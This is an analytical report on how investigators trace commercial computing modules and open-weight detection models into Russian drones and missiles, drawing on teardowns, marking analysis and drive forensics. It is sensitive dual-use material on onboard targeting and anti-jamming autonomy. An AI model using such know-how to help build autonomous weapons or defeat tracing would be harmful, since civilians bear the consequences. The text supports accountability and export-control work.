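# Tracing Commercial Chips and AI Models into Weapons

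## Parts, models and what tracing means

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a list of the parts inside the V2U, a small Russian attack drone. They included a Chinese motor, a Japanese image sensor and a Jetson Orin, a computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots. The service said the drone can search for targets and select them by itself, in a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025).

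Tracing a weapon means working out where its parts and software came from, who handled them, and what they did in the weapon. Investigators have long done this for rifles and ammunition, using factory stamps and the markings on crates. In the war in Ukraine they have also had to do it for civilian products, including AI models that anyone can download and small computers made for robots and factory machines. Schools and workshops buy the same computers, and hobbyists download the same models, so nothing about the products themselves identifies them as military.

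### Inside an autonomous weapon

An autonomous drone is in most respects an ordinary remote-controlled drone with a computer between the camera and the controls. This onboard computer runs the drone's software in flight and processes the camera's images. Its parts have separate names because different companies often make them. A chip is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. A module, such as the Jetson Orin, is a small board that holds a processor chip and its memory. The module plugs into a carrier board, a circuit board with sockets for cameras, storage and power. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the V2U's carrier board came from the Chinese firm Leetop, so the drone's computer has two makers in two countries.

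An object detector is the model that recognises things in the images. It draws a box around each object of a kind on its list, and outputs the box's position, a label such as "truck", and a score for how well the contents fit the label. It has no categories beyond its list. If its training images included trucks but no ambulances, it will tend to label an ambulance as a truck or miss it.

The flight controller is a second, much simpler computer, standard in hobby drones. It reads gyroscopes and accelerometers many times a second and adjusts the motors and control surfaces to keep the aircraft steady and on course. It also carries out steering corrections sent by a pilot or the onboard computer, but it does not recognise objects itself. The warhead is the only part of this hardware built for war. In the V2U it weighs 2.9 kilograms and combines a shaped charge with fragmentation and incendiary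 effects.

### Why the computing moves on board

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Jammers block that link with radio noise, and the pilot loses the aircraft, often before it reaches the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Ukraine's interest in machine vision, software that stores the image of a target and follows it, to this problem. A powerful computer on the ground would not help, because the drone would need the same link to reach it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that jamming makes remote servers infeasible, so the model has to run on the aircraft, within strict limits of size, weight and power.

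Those limits rule out the most advanced chips but still allow useful ones. Jetson computers contain a graphics processor, which performs many calculations in parallel and so can analyse video with little delay. They are small and, as Calibre Defence noted in its report on the V2U, cheap for their computing power, which is why Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio use them too. The onboard computer can also substitute for satellite navigation, which can be jammed. Ukrainian intelligence believes that the V2U compares what its camera sees with terrain photographs on a 128-gigabyte drive.

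Besides onboard software, both armies use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2024 and early 2025 they expanded their use of these drones faster than machine vision, because the machine-vision software was unreliable. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then veer into a pile of debris at the last moment. But a cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, so onboard software looks better for long flights. CSIS found a complete shift to onboard software in the V2U drone. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had a mobile-network modem, while those from October and November had no modem and therefore no signal to jam.

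### Holding a target and choosing one

Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection both put software in control of the last stretch of flight, and press reports often confuse them. In terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software tracks it. The ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. An operator locks onto something on the screen, the onboard software follows it by contrast and movement, and the attack continues even if the link fails. The software does not need to classify the target, and according to CSIS, the Molniya's does not.

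In autonomous target selection, software picks the object to strike. This takes an object detector or something like it, because the program has to tell a fuel tank from a shed. In July 2026 a Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, recounts that operators launched the drone toward a gas station and that software trained on objects such as propane tanks then chose the aim point. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way. People had chosen the gas station and the kinds of object the software would look for, and they had launched the drone, but nobody had approved the particular object to be hit.

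Until then, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, machine vision had worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a drone or its operator chooses the target, because the difference lies in software. The same model of drone has flown both ways, and a computer able to run a detector can also run a simple lock-on program. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile, but wrote in *War&Sanctions* (2026) only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

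### Weights, open and hosted

Two object detectors can run the same program code and still recognise different things because their weights differ. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. During training, a developer runs labelled examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data for a particular task. It needs far less data and computing than training from scratch because the model already has most of the general skill. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs without copying the existing model's weights.

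An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence says. The OECD uses nearly the same definition, and by its count in spring 2025, more than half of commercially available foundation models (large, general-purpose models) were open-weight. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and customers use it through an account, so the provider can keep logs, refuse a request or close the account. Because a hosted model needs a working connection, it cannot be used in a jammed drone, but an army can still use one at a headquarters.

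The word "model" covers things of very different size and purpose. A detector that fits in a drone may be smaller than a phone video. The language models that Russian developers adapt for government and military software, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, are many times larger. But all of them are files of weights, and many of the implications for tracing depend only on that.

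### From maker to weapon

A computing module usually passes through several hands. The maker designs and brands it. A distributor buys it from the maker and sells it to shops and companies. An intermediary buys it from a distributor or another intermediary and resells it, perhaps after building it into a larger device. Shipping goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. The weapon builder puts the module into a drone or missile, and the user, normally a military unit, launches it. One company can fill two of these roles, and a weapon builder may not be a company. The Molniya drone, for example, began in the garages of volunteer engineers before the Russian state paid for mass production.

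The maker can usually see only the start of this chain. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Jetson in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not sold in Russia but was available through resale markets. For the V2U, investigators know the weapon at the end of the chain and some of the suppliers before it. Ukraine's intelligence service named a Russian company, Khimevraziya, and two Chinese ones, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, as key suppliers of components, according to UNITED24 Media. But when the parts list came out, it was unclear which company had developed the drone.

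Models have their own supply chain. A developer trains a model and publishes the weights, usually on a website that hosts thousands of others. Someone downloads and fine-tunes it, and may publish the result, which someone else can adapt again. The two chains meet when someone building a weapon loads the model onto the module. Until then, the chip's maker and the model's developer may have had no contact with each other or with an army.

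An investigator can trace a chain in either direction. Forward tracing starts from a known sale and follows invoices, shipping papers and customs declarations toward whoever ended up with the goods. The final recipient often remains uncertain, because the trail stops at the first buyer who resells without records or lies on a form. Backward tracing starts from a wreck. In a teardown, specialists dismantle the weapon, photograph it and document every part, and then they try to find out how each part got there. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence does this with the country's research institutes and publishes the results; its August 2026 update added 35 components. The end of the chain is certain because the part was in the weapon, but the investigator has to reconstruct the route. Tracing is strongest when the two directions are combined and a serial number from a wreck turns up in a seller's records.

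### Four questions

A trace may establish who made a part or model, how it travelled, who built it into the weapon, and what it did there. Markings on the part or the maker's confirmation establish who made it, and trade records show how it travelled. Investigators use factory labels, captured documents and intelligence to identify who built it into the weapon. To determine what it did there, they need the software, ideally intact, and some knowledge of the orders people gave.

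Who made a part, how it reached a weapon and what it did there are separate questions. CSIS examined 705 AI-relevant parts from Russian drones in Ukraine's database as of January 2026 and found that more than half came from companies with headquarters in the United States and less than 9 percent from Chinese companies. Yet CSIS names China as the main channel through which such components reach Russia. It also states that its count does not suggest intentional support by the makers. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), the lawyer Mitch Jackson argues that a computer inside a missile proves that the hardware was present, but that proving the weapon chose its target requires evidence about the software and the human chain of command.

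### Counted objects and copied files

Each Jetson module has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time, and its maker knows how many it shipped. In principle, stock records and customs forms could account for every unit as it passes from one owner to the next, and a border officer could seize one. In practice, this accounting works only if every seller keeps records and tells the truth.

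A file of model weights has no serial number to distinguish it from its copies, which are identical to it. Copying also leaves the original in place. Download counts don't include the further copies that users may make on memory cards and private servers. Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, and users can remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an assessment of open-weight AI policy. The aims of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include tools to trace the origin of harmful models already in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone cannot be relied on once weights are public.

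An investigator can use the file's contents to identify the model, whereas a serial number identifies a unit. If the drone's storage survives unencrypted, as Ukrainian investigators found with the modules from Zaporizhzhia, an investigator may have the complete model and can compare it number by number with public releases. An exact match would identify the model but not who downloaded it or when, because every other copy would match equally well. If the weapon builder fine-tuned the model first, its numbers will have changed and there will be no exact match, even though most of what the model does still comes from the original developer.

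Governments mainly use export controls and sanctions listings to restrict the movement of goods and money, and both also cover software to some extent. An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. In a sanctions listing, a government names a person or company and forbids dealings with them.

A model licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use a model, and it may prohibit military use. It is unrelated to an export licence. Developers can also mark a model before release with a weight watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the weights, or a fingerprint, which is a secret set of inputs that the marked model answers differently from an unmarked one. If a model has no mark, an investigator can still run a lineage test, which compares two models to judge whether one was derived from the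 other.

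## Identifying the computers found in wreckage

Weapons that failed leave the most useful wrecks for backward tracing. A drone that explodes at its target leaves fragments, but one brought down by jamming or gunfire may still have its circuit boards and the data on its memory card. Ukrainian soldiers collect the remains and pass them to forensic institutes, which take them apart. *New components from Shaheds, Kalibr and Iskanders*, published by Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), credits both groups for the finds it lists. The NACP set up the country's public database of such parts.

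### Taking a weapon apart

Before any technical work begins, whoever collects a wreck has to record where and when they found it, and everyone who handles it afterwards has to sign for it. Otherwise nobody can show later that a particular circuit board came out of a particular drone, especially where several weapons fell close together. Some published analyses lack such a record. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's analysis for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, relies on pictures of dismantled Lancets that Ukrainian military intelligence and private individuals had posted online.

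Technicians photograph the whole wreck, then open it and photograph each circuit board in place before removing anything. After removal, the photographs are the only record of where each part sat and how it was connected, which is evidence of what it did. If one cable runs from the computer to the camera and another to the flight controller, the computer was probably processing images and sending steering corrections.

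Investigators take close-up photographs last. A module's label is usually legible to the naked eye, but some markings are much smaller. Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026), in *German parts make their way into Russian drones*, reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the model and batch numbers on the tiny transistors in Russia's Geran attack drones are visible only under a microscope. Weapon builders sometimes cover the markings. Faragasso found pictures of a Lancet in which tape hid the logo on the electric motor. The tape did little to hide the motor's identity, because it was a Czech model popular with model-aircraft hobbyists and other pictures showed the same type without tape.

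The number of parts identified in a teardown depends partly on how long the specialists spend on it. The NACP's notice lists more than 150 identified components from one Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. The samples of this drone already in the database had far fewer identified components.

### Reading the marks

Investigators can learn different things from the marks on an electronic part. A part number identifies the product and can be used to find its maker and data sheet. A lot code identifies the production batch, which may contain thousands of identical parts. A date code shows when the part was made or packaged, usually with two digits for the year and two for the week, so 2510 means the tenth week of 2025. Serial numbers, which identify single units, are rare on small chips. A Jetson module has one on its label and a copy in a small memory chip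 on the board, so the number can survive a fire that destroys the label.

A date code gives only the earliest date a weapon could have been built. After the factory packaged the chip, someone had to mount it on a module, sell the module, ship it and build it into the weapon. The gap can be short. In 2023 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined an Iranian drone that had come down over Ukraine in April and found a part that had apparently left a Chinese factory in January. With only about three months in between, the part cannot have come from an old stockpile. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine launches public database tracking foreign components in Russian, Iranian weaponry* includes a photograph of the part.

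Older dates prove much less. In January 2024, German customs told the arms company Rheinmetall that fuel pumps from its subsidiary Pierburg, dating from July 2020 and made as spare parts for cars, had reached Russia. The pumps could have entered Russia lawfully before the invasion of February 2022, or a trader could have bought old stock and sent it there later. Rheinmetall told Oshuev and Berdnyk that it had not delivered the pumps and did not know who had.

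### Asking the maker

Counterfeit parts have false markings, so sometimes only the maker can tell whether a part is genuine. Ukraine's database attributes a fuel pump from a Geran-3 to Bosch, but the company told Deutsche Welle that the pump was "not a Bosch product" and might be one of the many counterfeits in circulation. Makers have an interest in denying such finds, but Bosch also confirmed that a push-button switch from a Shahed-136 was its own, which makes its denial about the pump more believable.

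False identifications seem to be uncommon. According to Hunterbrook's *How Western Tech Powers Russia’s War Against Ukrainian Civilians*, the Ukrainian anti-corruption watchdog NAKO checked 228 components that military sources had identified in the Su-34, a Russian fighter-bomber, and confirmed 227 of them.

Manufacturers usually do no more than confirm the product. When The New York Times sent Nvidia photographs of hardware from the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, the company confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin. It said it cannot track each device after sale, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Deutsche Welle got similar answers from five German manufacturers whose parts appear in the Ukrainian database. All said they do not supply Russia, and none named a buyer.

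They gave different reasons, some better than others. Infineon, whose transistors make up a large part of the German finds, produces around 30 billion chips a year, so a batch number can at best narrow the search to the distributors who received that batch. Würth Elektronik could not rule out that Russia was using up stock from before the sanctions. TDK Electronics pointed out that someone can strip imported washing machines or cars for parts. If a chip reached a drone that way, TDK's sales records would lead to an appliance factory that had done nothing wrong.

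### The Ukrainian portal and Conflict Armament Research

Ukraine publishes its teardowns on a website called War & Sanctions. The database opened in December 2023 with more than 2,000 components from Russian and Iranian weapons (NACP, 2023), and Ukrainian military intelligence now runs it. By 27 June 2025 it held 4,876 components from 170 weapons (War & Sanctions, *Components in the aggressor`s weapon*, 2025). The latest totals, from 13 November 2026, are 6,377 components from 214 weapons, up from 6,107 components and 208 weapons on 30 September (War & Sanctions, *Foreign components in weapons*).

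Visitors can sort the list by manufacturer or by the country of the manufacturer's headquarters, and the entries include photographs and markings. Most entries don't record who bought the part or how it travelled. The site instead advises manufacturers whose products turn up in weapons to investigate, map their supply chains and notify governments.

Conflict Armament Research contacts manufacturers directly. Its *Publications* page describes the method as documenting weapons "at the point of use" and then tracking them through the chains of supply. Its investigators examine and photograph the objects in person, then send the manufacturer a trace request, a letter with the photographs and markings that asks the company to confirm the product and identify the first buyer. If the company answers, the investigators send that buyer the same questions, and continue until someone does not know or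 does not reply. They have no power to compel an answer.

In July 2022 a team spent five days in Ukraine documenting parts from a Ka-52 helicopter, cruise missiles, drones and communications equipment that Ukrainian authorities had recovered. By then Conflict Armament Research had identified more than 650 models of foreign component, from 144 manufacturers, in Russian equipment. Many were made after 2014, when the European Union and the United States first imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and a few as recently as 2021. The investigators used the date codes, as Ukraine does now, to show that parts had kept reaching Russian weapon makers after the restrictions began.

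These 650 models cannot be compared with the portal's 6,377 components. Conflict Armament Research counted distinct models, while the portal lists components under the weapons they came from, so one model of chip can appear several times. The portal gives officials the long, current list they need to decide which goods to restrict. A prosecutor needs to identify a particular sale to a particular buyer, and a successful trace request can do that.

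Ukraine's government is a party to the war and publishes its finds partly to win support for sanctions. This affects which finds get attention and how officials describe them, but it is no reason to doubt the photographs, which outsiders can inspect. Conflict Armament Research takes no side in the war, though in July 2022 it depended on Ukrainian authorities for access to the wreckage.

### The computer in the Monochrome missile

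On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported that a Jetson Orin module had been found inside an S-71M Monochrome, and included a photograph of the module. The S-71M is an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres and a 250-kilogram warhead. Russia can launch it from a Su-57 fighter or a large S-70 drone.

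"Jetson Orin" is a family of modules, so the name alone does not identify the specific module. The processor's markings include the string "SNVUP6.MOP TE980M-A1", according to 凤凰网's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Tom's Hardware. TE980M-A1 is the part number, and SNVUP6.MOP looks like a lot code. The module resembled an Orin NX with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matched the part number to the 16-gigabyte version.

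The Orin NX is an ordinary commercial product that Nvidia has shipped since 2023. 凤凰网 puts annual sales in the hundreds of thousands or even millions. One German shop lists it at 685 euros including tax. The module can perform up to 157 trillion simple calculations a second.

Press reports disagree about when the chip was made. The Insider and 凤凰网 date it to March 2025 and HotHardware to October 2025, all citing the markings that Ukraine published. A misread date code could explain the difference. If the code is 2510, reading the last two digits as a week gives early March, and reading them as a month gives October. The industry usually uses the week, which favours March.

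The model name alone shows that the module reached Russia after Nvidia had left. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* noted that Nvidia closed its Russian offices and ended direct sales to the country in 2022, and released this version of the Orin NX a year later. The date code narrows the period much further, because at most 17 months passed between the packaging of the chip and the Ukrainian announcement. In that time somebody sold the module, moved it to Russia and built it into a missile, which then flew and crashed. Someone was therefore supplying Russian weapon makers with current Nvidia products in 2025 or 2026.

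Nvidia answered that "Pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels." The module could be second-hand, but its first owner would have had to give it up within months. Unused stock from a distributor or reseller fits the dates at least as well. In 2025, after reports of a Jetson Orin in a new version of the Shahed, Nvidia said it would cut off any distributor who broke American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. In its 2026 statement, Nvidia promised "appropriate action" against any customer who broke them and did not mention distributors. It did not identify a seller in either statement.

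The buyer and the route therefore remain unknown. Nvidia could use the module's serial number to identify the first company that received it, if the label or the memory chip survived. Tracing it further would depend on the records of resellers, many of them in China and Hong Kong.

The computer's role in the missile is also uncertain. HotHardware suggests that it processed images from a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01, to find targets and correct the missile's course in the last part of its flight. But the Ukrainian announcement lists that camera as part of a different weapon, the jet-powered Geran-4 drone. The Monochrome may have the same camera, and image processing is the most likely use for such a module, but the hardware alone is not enough to tell whether the computer chose a target, followed one or only helped to navigate.

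### Lancet, Klyn and Geran-2

Russian designers were using Nvidia modules well before the Orin. In March 2023, a dismantled Lancet, an attack drone controlled by a ground operator, turned out to contain a Jetson TX2 and a Xilinx Zynq, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for tasks such as handling video. Faragasso credits the Jetson with letting the drone seek and track objects autonomously, but the same report also describes a more modest role, in which the module helps identify possible targets and relays the information to the operator. Pictures confirm that the module was there, but the claims about autonomy are based on press reports and on what the hardware can do.

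The Lancet's computer is also harder to date than the missile's. Nvidia introduced the TX2 in 2017, so a Russian company could have bought one legally years before the invasion. Without a date code, a TX2 found in a wreck from early 2023 does not show whether supplies continued after 2022.

The TX2 turned up again in the Klyn, a small attack drone from the Russian company Roboavia. Ukrainian intelligence published details of its parts in May 2026, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine intel exposes foreign components inside Russia's new AI-powered Klyn drone* (2026) lists them. The flight controller is a Cube Orange from Australia, and the satellite-navigation unit and radio module are Chinese. The TX2 detects a target and locks onto it without direct control by an operator. Civilians can buy almost everything in the Klyn except the airframe and the warhead, which helps a small company but also leaves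 investigators several foreign makers to question.

Geran-2 (Shahed-136) drones can contain quite different electronics, so finding a Jetson in one does not show that another has one. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin in a version with a camera and video guidance, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The module compared camera images with stored models of objects, either to steer the drone in its final approach or to select a target. Another version has a passive radar seeker, which homes in on the signals of air-defence radars and needs no image recognition.

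Many Geran-2 drones contain a much cheaper computer, the Raspberry Pi. This is a British single-board computer that schools use to teach programming. The Telegram channel Polkovnik Gsh, which has links to Ukraine's armed forces, reported that the Raspberry Pi is the core of a unit that workers at the Alabuga drone factory call "Borshch", and that Russia had obtained more than 40,000 of the boards. Litnarovych relayed the claim in *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions*. Photographs from military intelligence confirm that a Raspberry Pi was in a Russian attack drone, but the channel is the only source for the figure of 40,000. That number is at least plausible, since a senior Ukrainian intelligence officer said in August 2025 that Russia aimed to build 40,000 Geran-2 drones a year.

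The Raspberry Pi in the Geran-2 sends back data on the drone's position and condition (telemetry), which needs no AI. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya, has a Raspberry Pi 5 and a small Chinese PC that runs Windows 11. A Raspberry Pi can also run a small object detector, though much more slowly than a Jetson. If export controls made Jetsons scarce, Russian engineers could still use Raspberry Pis, but would lose speed and accuracy.

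### What a count of parts measures

For its April 2026 report, CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant parts in the portal, consisting of 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States account for about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, the largest national share in each group. Their parts add up to roughly 390, or 56 percent of the total.

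These are shares of database entries, which have no fixed relation to the number of parts Russia uses. Each Geran contains between eight and twelve German transistors, according to Ukrainian intelligence, so 40,000 drones a year would need between 320,000 and 480,000. The database listed about 50 German transistors when Deutsche Welle looked. A part from a rare missile counts as much as a part from a drone that Russia builds by the thousand. The count also gives extra weight to the weapons that specialists examined most closely, such as the Shahed, with its 150 components.

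CSIS calls the components "AI-enabling", which is accurate in the sense that an AI system requires parts of these kinds, but most of the processors on the portal's list are probably not AI accelerators, the chips designed to run models quickly. The word "processor" covers the Jetson, but also the simple chips that read a sensor or manage a radio, and a drone may have several of those. Several manufacturers on the list, including the American company Atmel and the Chinese company Espressif, are known for such simple chips. Published finds have placed Jetsons in about half a dozen types of Russian weapon, a small number compared with 465 processors. Memory is even less specific to AI, since a remote-controlled drone with no AI needs it too.

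The count assigns nationality by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters. When one company buys another, the portal often lists the new owner beside the old brand, so Burr-Brown is listed with Texas Instruments. American chip companies such as Nvidia mostly design their products and pay factories in Asia to make them. The V2U's computer has no single nationality because it combines an American module with a Chinese carrier board.

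Old wrecks also stay in the database. *Most of 2,500 foreign components Ukraine found in Russian weapons* (Fornusek, 2023) reported that American producers accounted for nearly three quarters of the roughly 2,500 parts listed in December 2023. A representative of Ukrainian military intelligence told Oshuev and Berdnyk in 2026 that the American share in some types of Shahed had been as high as 80 percent in 2023, but that up to 60 percent of the components now came from China. This is compatible with the CSIS figure of under 9 percent for the Chinese share, because CSIS leaves out motors and radios, which are often Chinese, and includes weapons that fell years ago. The official's "from China" may also include American chips that Russian buyers obtained there, which CSIS would count as American.

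## Finding the AI model inside a recovered drone

A Jetson in a wreck shows that the weapon could have run an object detector. Investigators have to read the files on the drive beside the computer to learn whether it did and what its builders wanted to hit. Ukrainian specialists have done some of this work on two Russian drones, the V2U and the Molniya, and have described what they found. They have not published the files, so outsiders can judge only the descriptions, which takes some knowledge of how detectors work and what a drive can preserve.

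### From a picture to a list of objects

A detector takes in one picture at a time, as numbers for the colour of each pixel. YOLOv5, which the company Ultralytics released in 2020 and anyone can download, usually scales the picture to 640 by 640 pixels and processes it in a single pass. It computes a row of numbers for each of about 25,000 candidate boxes. Four give the box's position and size, a fifth is a score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and the rest are scores for each class, or kind of object, on the model's list. A short program then discards boxes with low scores and duplicates that overlap a better box, usually leaving a handful. Other software on the drone can choose one of these and steer toward its centre.

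The network outputs only numbers. If class 0 gets a high score, the software looks up class 0 in a list of names that the developer wrote for training and finds, for example, "truck". The list is good evidence of what the developer wanted to detect, because someone has to collect hundreds or thousands of pictures and draw a box around every object, and few people would do that for objects they don't care about. The standard release of YOLOv5 recognises 80 everyday things, including people, cars, dogs and umbrellas, so finding it unchanged in a drone would reveal little about the builder's intentions. It has no class for propane tanks, so if a YOLOv5 model recognises them, someone has trained it on pictures of them.

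Sometimes the class names are missing. The investigator can still easily work out the number of classes, because each row of a YOLOv5 model's output has five numbers plus one per class. The standard release has 80 classes, so its rows have 85 numbers, and a row of eight would mean three classes. The investigator can then run pictures of tanks, cars and fuel pumps through the model and note which score rises. This can only confirm guesses, so a class stays unidentified if nobody tries a picture of the right object.

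Even a complete list of the objects a model can detect does not show what the builder meant to do with each one. *YOLOv5-Based Object Detection for Emergency Response in Aerial Imagery* (2024) describes training the same network to help emergency services. A weapon builder might include a class for ambulances so that the weapon avoids them. The instruction to attack or avoid is in the program that receives the detector's output, so investigators need that code as well as the model.

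### What survives on the drive

The Orin NX and Orin Nano, the smaller modules in the Orin family, have no built-in storage for large files, so builders plug a separate drive into the carrier board. A soldier who recovers the module but not the drive has probably left the model behind. Analysts normally copy the drive bit by bit before they power anything on, because a running computer overwrites old data. They also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit, so that others can later check that they have the same data.

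The detector may be a tiny part of the data investigators find. The small version of YOLOv5 takes up about 14 megabytes, far less than a thousandth of the V2U's drive. Terrain photographs take up far more space and show which area the drone was prepared to cross. Details in them, such as a building that has since burned down, can help date the photographs. Settings files may contain the programmed destination and the lowest confidence score at which the software will attack.

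Flight logs would be the most valuable files because they could record which objects the detector found, which one the software chose, and when. The other files show only what the builders prepared. But the builders may not bother to keep logs, since a one-way drone doesn't return, and press accounts of the Molniya's data don't mention any.

If the builder encrypted the drive, analysts without the key see only random-looking data and can learn only from the hardware. Nvidia's software for the Jetson includes disk encryption, but the Molniya's builders left their files readable, for reasons nobody has explained. Newspapers reported in August 2026 that Ukraine had read the files. That gave the builders a strong reason to start encrypting, so analysts may learn less from later wrecks.

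Developers also often compile a model, converting it to run fast on one type of computer. Nvidia's tool for this, TensorRT, merges steps of the calculation and can round the weights to fewer digits. A student project described on the website *Quetzal Drone* uses it to run a YOLO detector on a Jetson Orin Nano. Compiling usually removes the class names that a file in YOLOv5's own format normally contains. The weights may also no longer match those of a public release one by one, which makes the model's origin harder to find. An investigator with the same type of module can still run the compiled model on test pictures.

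### The V2U

The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and can fly for up to an hour at a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", reported many of the early sightings. In mid-May 2025 he wrote that the drones were active in three areas of the front and flew 30 to 50 sorties a day, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

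Published accounts disagree about the board that holds the Jetson. Ukrainian military intelligence called it a Leetop A203 in the June 2025 statement that Hubina quoted, and Militarnyi and Calibre Defence repeated the name. Later that month, *The latest kamikaze drone with an American Nvidia Jetson Orin processor* (2025), on the Russian news site www1.ru, identified it as a Leetop A603, as did CSIS in 2026. The A603 seems more likely, because Leetop sells it as a carrier board for the Orin NX and Orin Nano. But the Ukrainian specialists had the drone itself, and the builders may have used both boards at different times. A clear photograph of the lettering on the board would settle the question. The difference matters because an investigator who asked Leetop about the wrong product would get the wrong list of customers.

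The modem matters more for determining who chose the targets. In the early V2U drones it held a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and Ukrainian intelligence said that a pilot could use this connection to fly the drone by its camera. The same drone could therefore search for targets by itself or attack one that a person had picked. The later drones that had no modem could not have been flown over the mobile network.

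The best-known V2U attack came before that change. On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the marketplace. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that the drones choose targets and act as a group, because they left a planned mission after detecting the crowd. But the drones Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so one or more pilots could have directed this attack.

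If the software did choose the marketplace, Long War Journal suggests that the model may not yet reliably tell civilian targets from military ones, or that its developers may have told it to target civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. Calibre Defence points out that howitzers and armoured vehicles are easy for a detector to recognise because little else on a battlefield looks like them. A soldier's car is harder to tell from a civilian's. The model's class list would help decide between the two explanations, because the choice of the marketplace would be a mistake if the list had only armoured vehicles on it, but would look intended if the list included cars.

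The class list could also help test a claim about swarms. Some V2U drones have brightly coloured wings, and Beskrestnov believes the drones use the colours to recognise each other. CSIS says this is consistent with how the drones fly but cannot be confirmed. If the detector had classes for the wing markings, that would nearly prove the claim.

Ukrainian specialists have studied at least some of the V2U's software. Beskrestnov said that captured drones contained separate names for strike, reconnaissance and courier versions, according to dev.ua's *Russian AI drone V2U gets new version* (2025). The reconnaissance version lands by parachute, so its users can recover its pictures and could use them to train the detector. In May, Beskrestnov had guessed that the Russians were flying the drones to train the detector. Calibre Defence replied that this would work only if they got the drones or their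 data back, which the reconnaissance version would allow.

### Where the YOLOv5 claim comes from

CSIS wrote in April 2026 that the V2U "reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 neural network". If this is true, the V2U is a clear case of a public AI model in an autonomous weapon, and Ultralytics' licence terms become relevant. The passage links to Ultralytics' general documentation for the detector and to a YouTube video. No known earlier publication names the network, and the intelligence statement of June 2025 referred only to "artificial intelligence", so the claim rests at best on the video.

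The same sentence in the CSIS report raises a second difficulty, because it describes the drone as recognising vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". Semantic classification means deciding what kind of thing an object is, which YOLOv5 does with its class scores. Detecting motion also requires comparing successive pictures, and YOLOv5 processes one picture at a time, so it cannot detect motion by itself.

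Several things could explain why the two descriptions differ. The drone may run two programs, a detector that finds a vehicle and a simpler tracker that then follows it by contrast and movement. The builders may have trained YOLOv5 with a single class, "target", so that it finds things worth attacking without sorting them into types. The author may have meant only that the software doesn't understand context, such as whether a car belongs to a soldier. Or the description of lock-on software may have been carried over by mistake from the same report's account of the Molniya, which uses very similar words. The combination of detector and tracker is common in robotics and seems the most likely explanation, but someone with access to the drone's storage drive could check in an afternoon.

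Even if the network is YOLOv5, that does not show how much the Russian developers changed it. The standard release recognises people, cars, trucks and buses, although it was trained mostly on photographs taken at ground level and does worse on images taken from above. A builder could have used it unchanged in a drone that attacks vehicles, or spent months fine-tuning it on battlefield pictures. The word "trained" does not distinguish between these cases, because every working network is trained.

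### The Molniya tests in Zaporizhzhia

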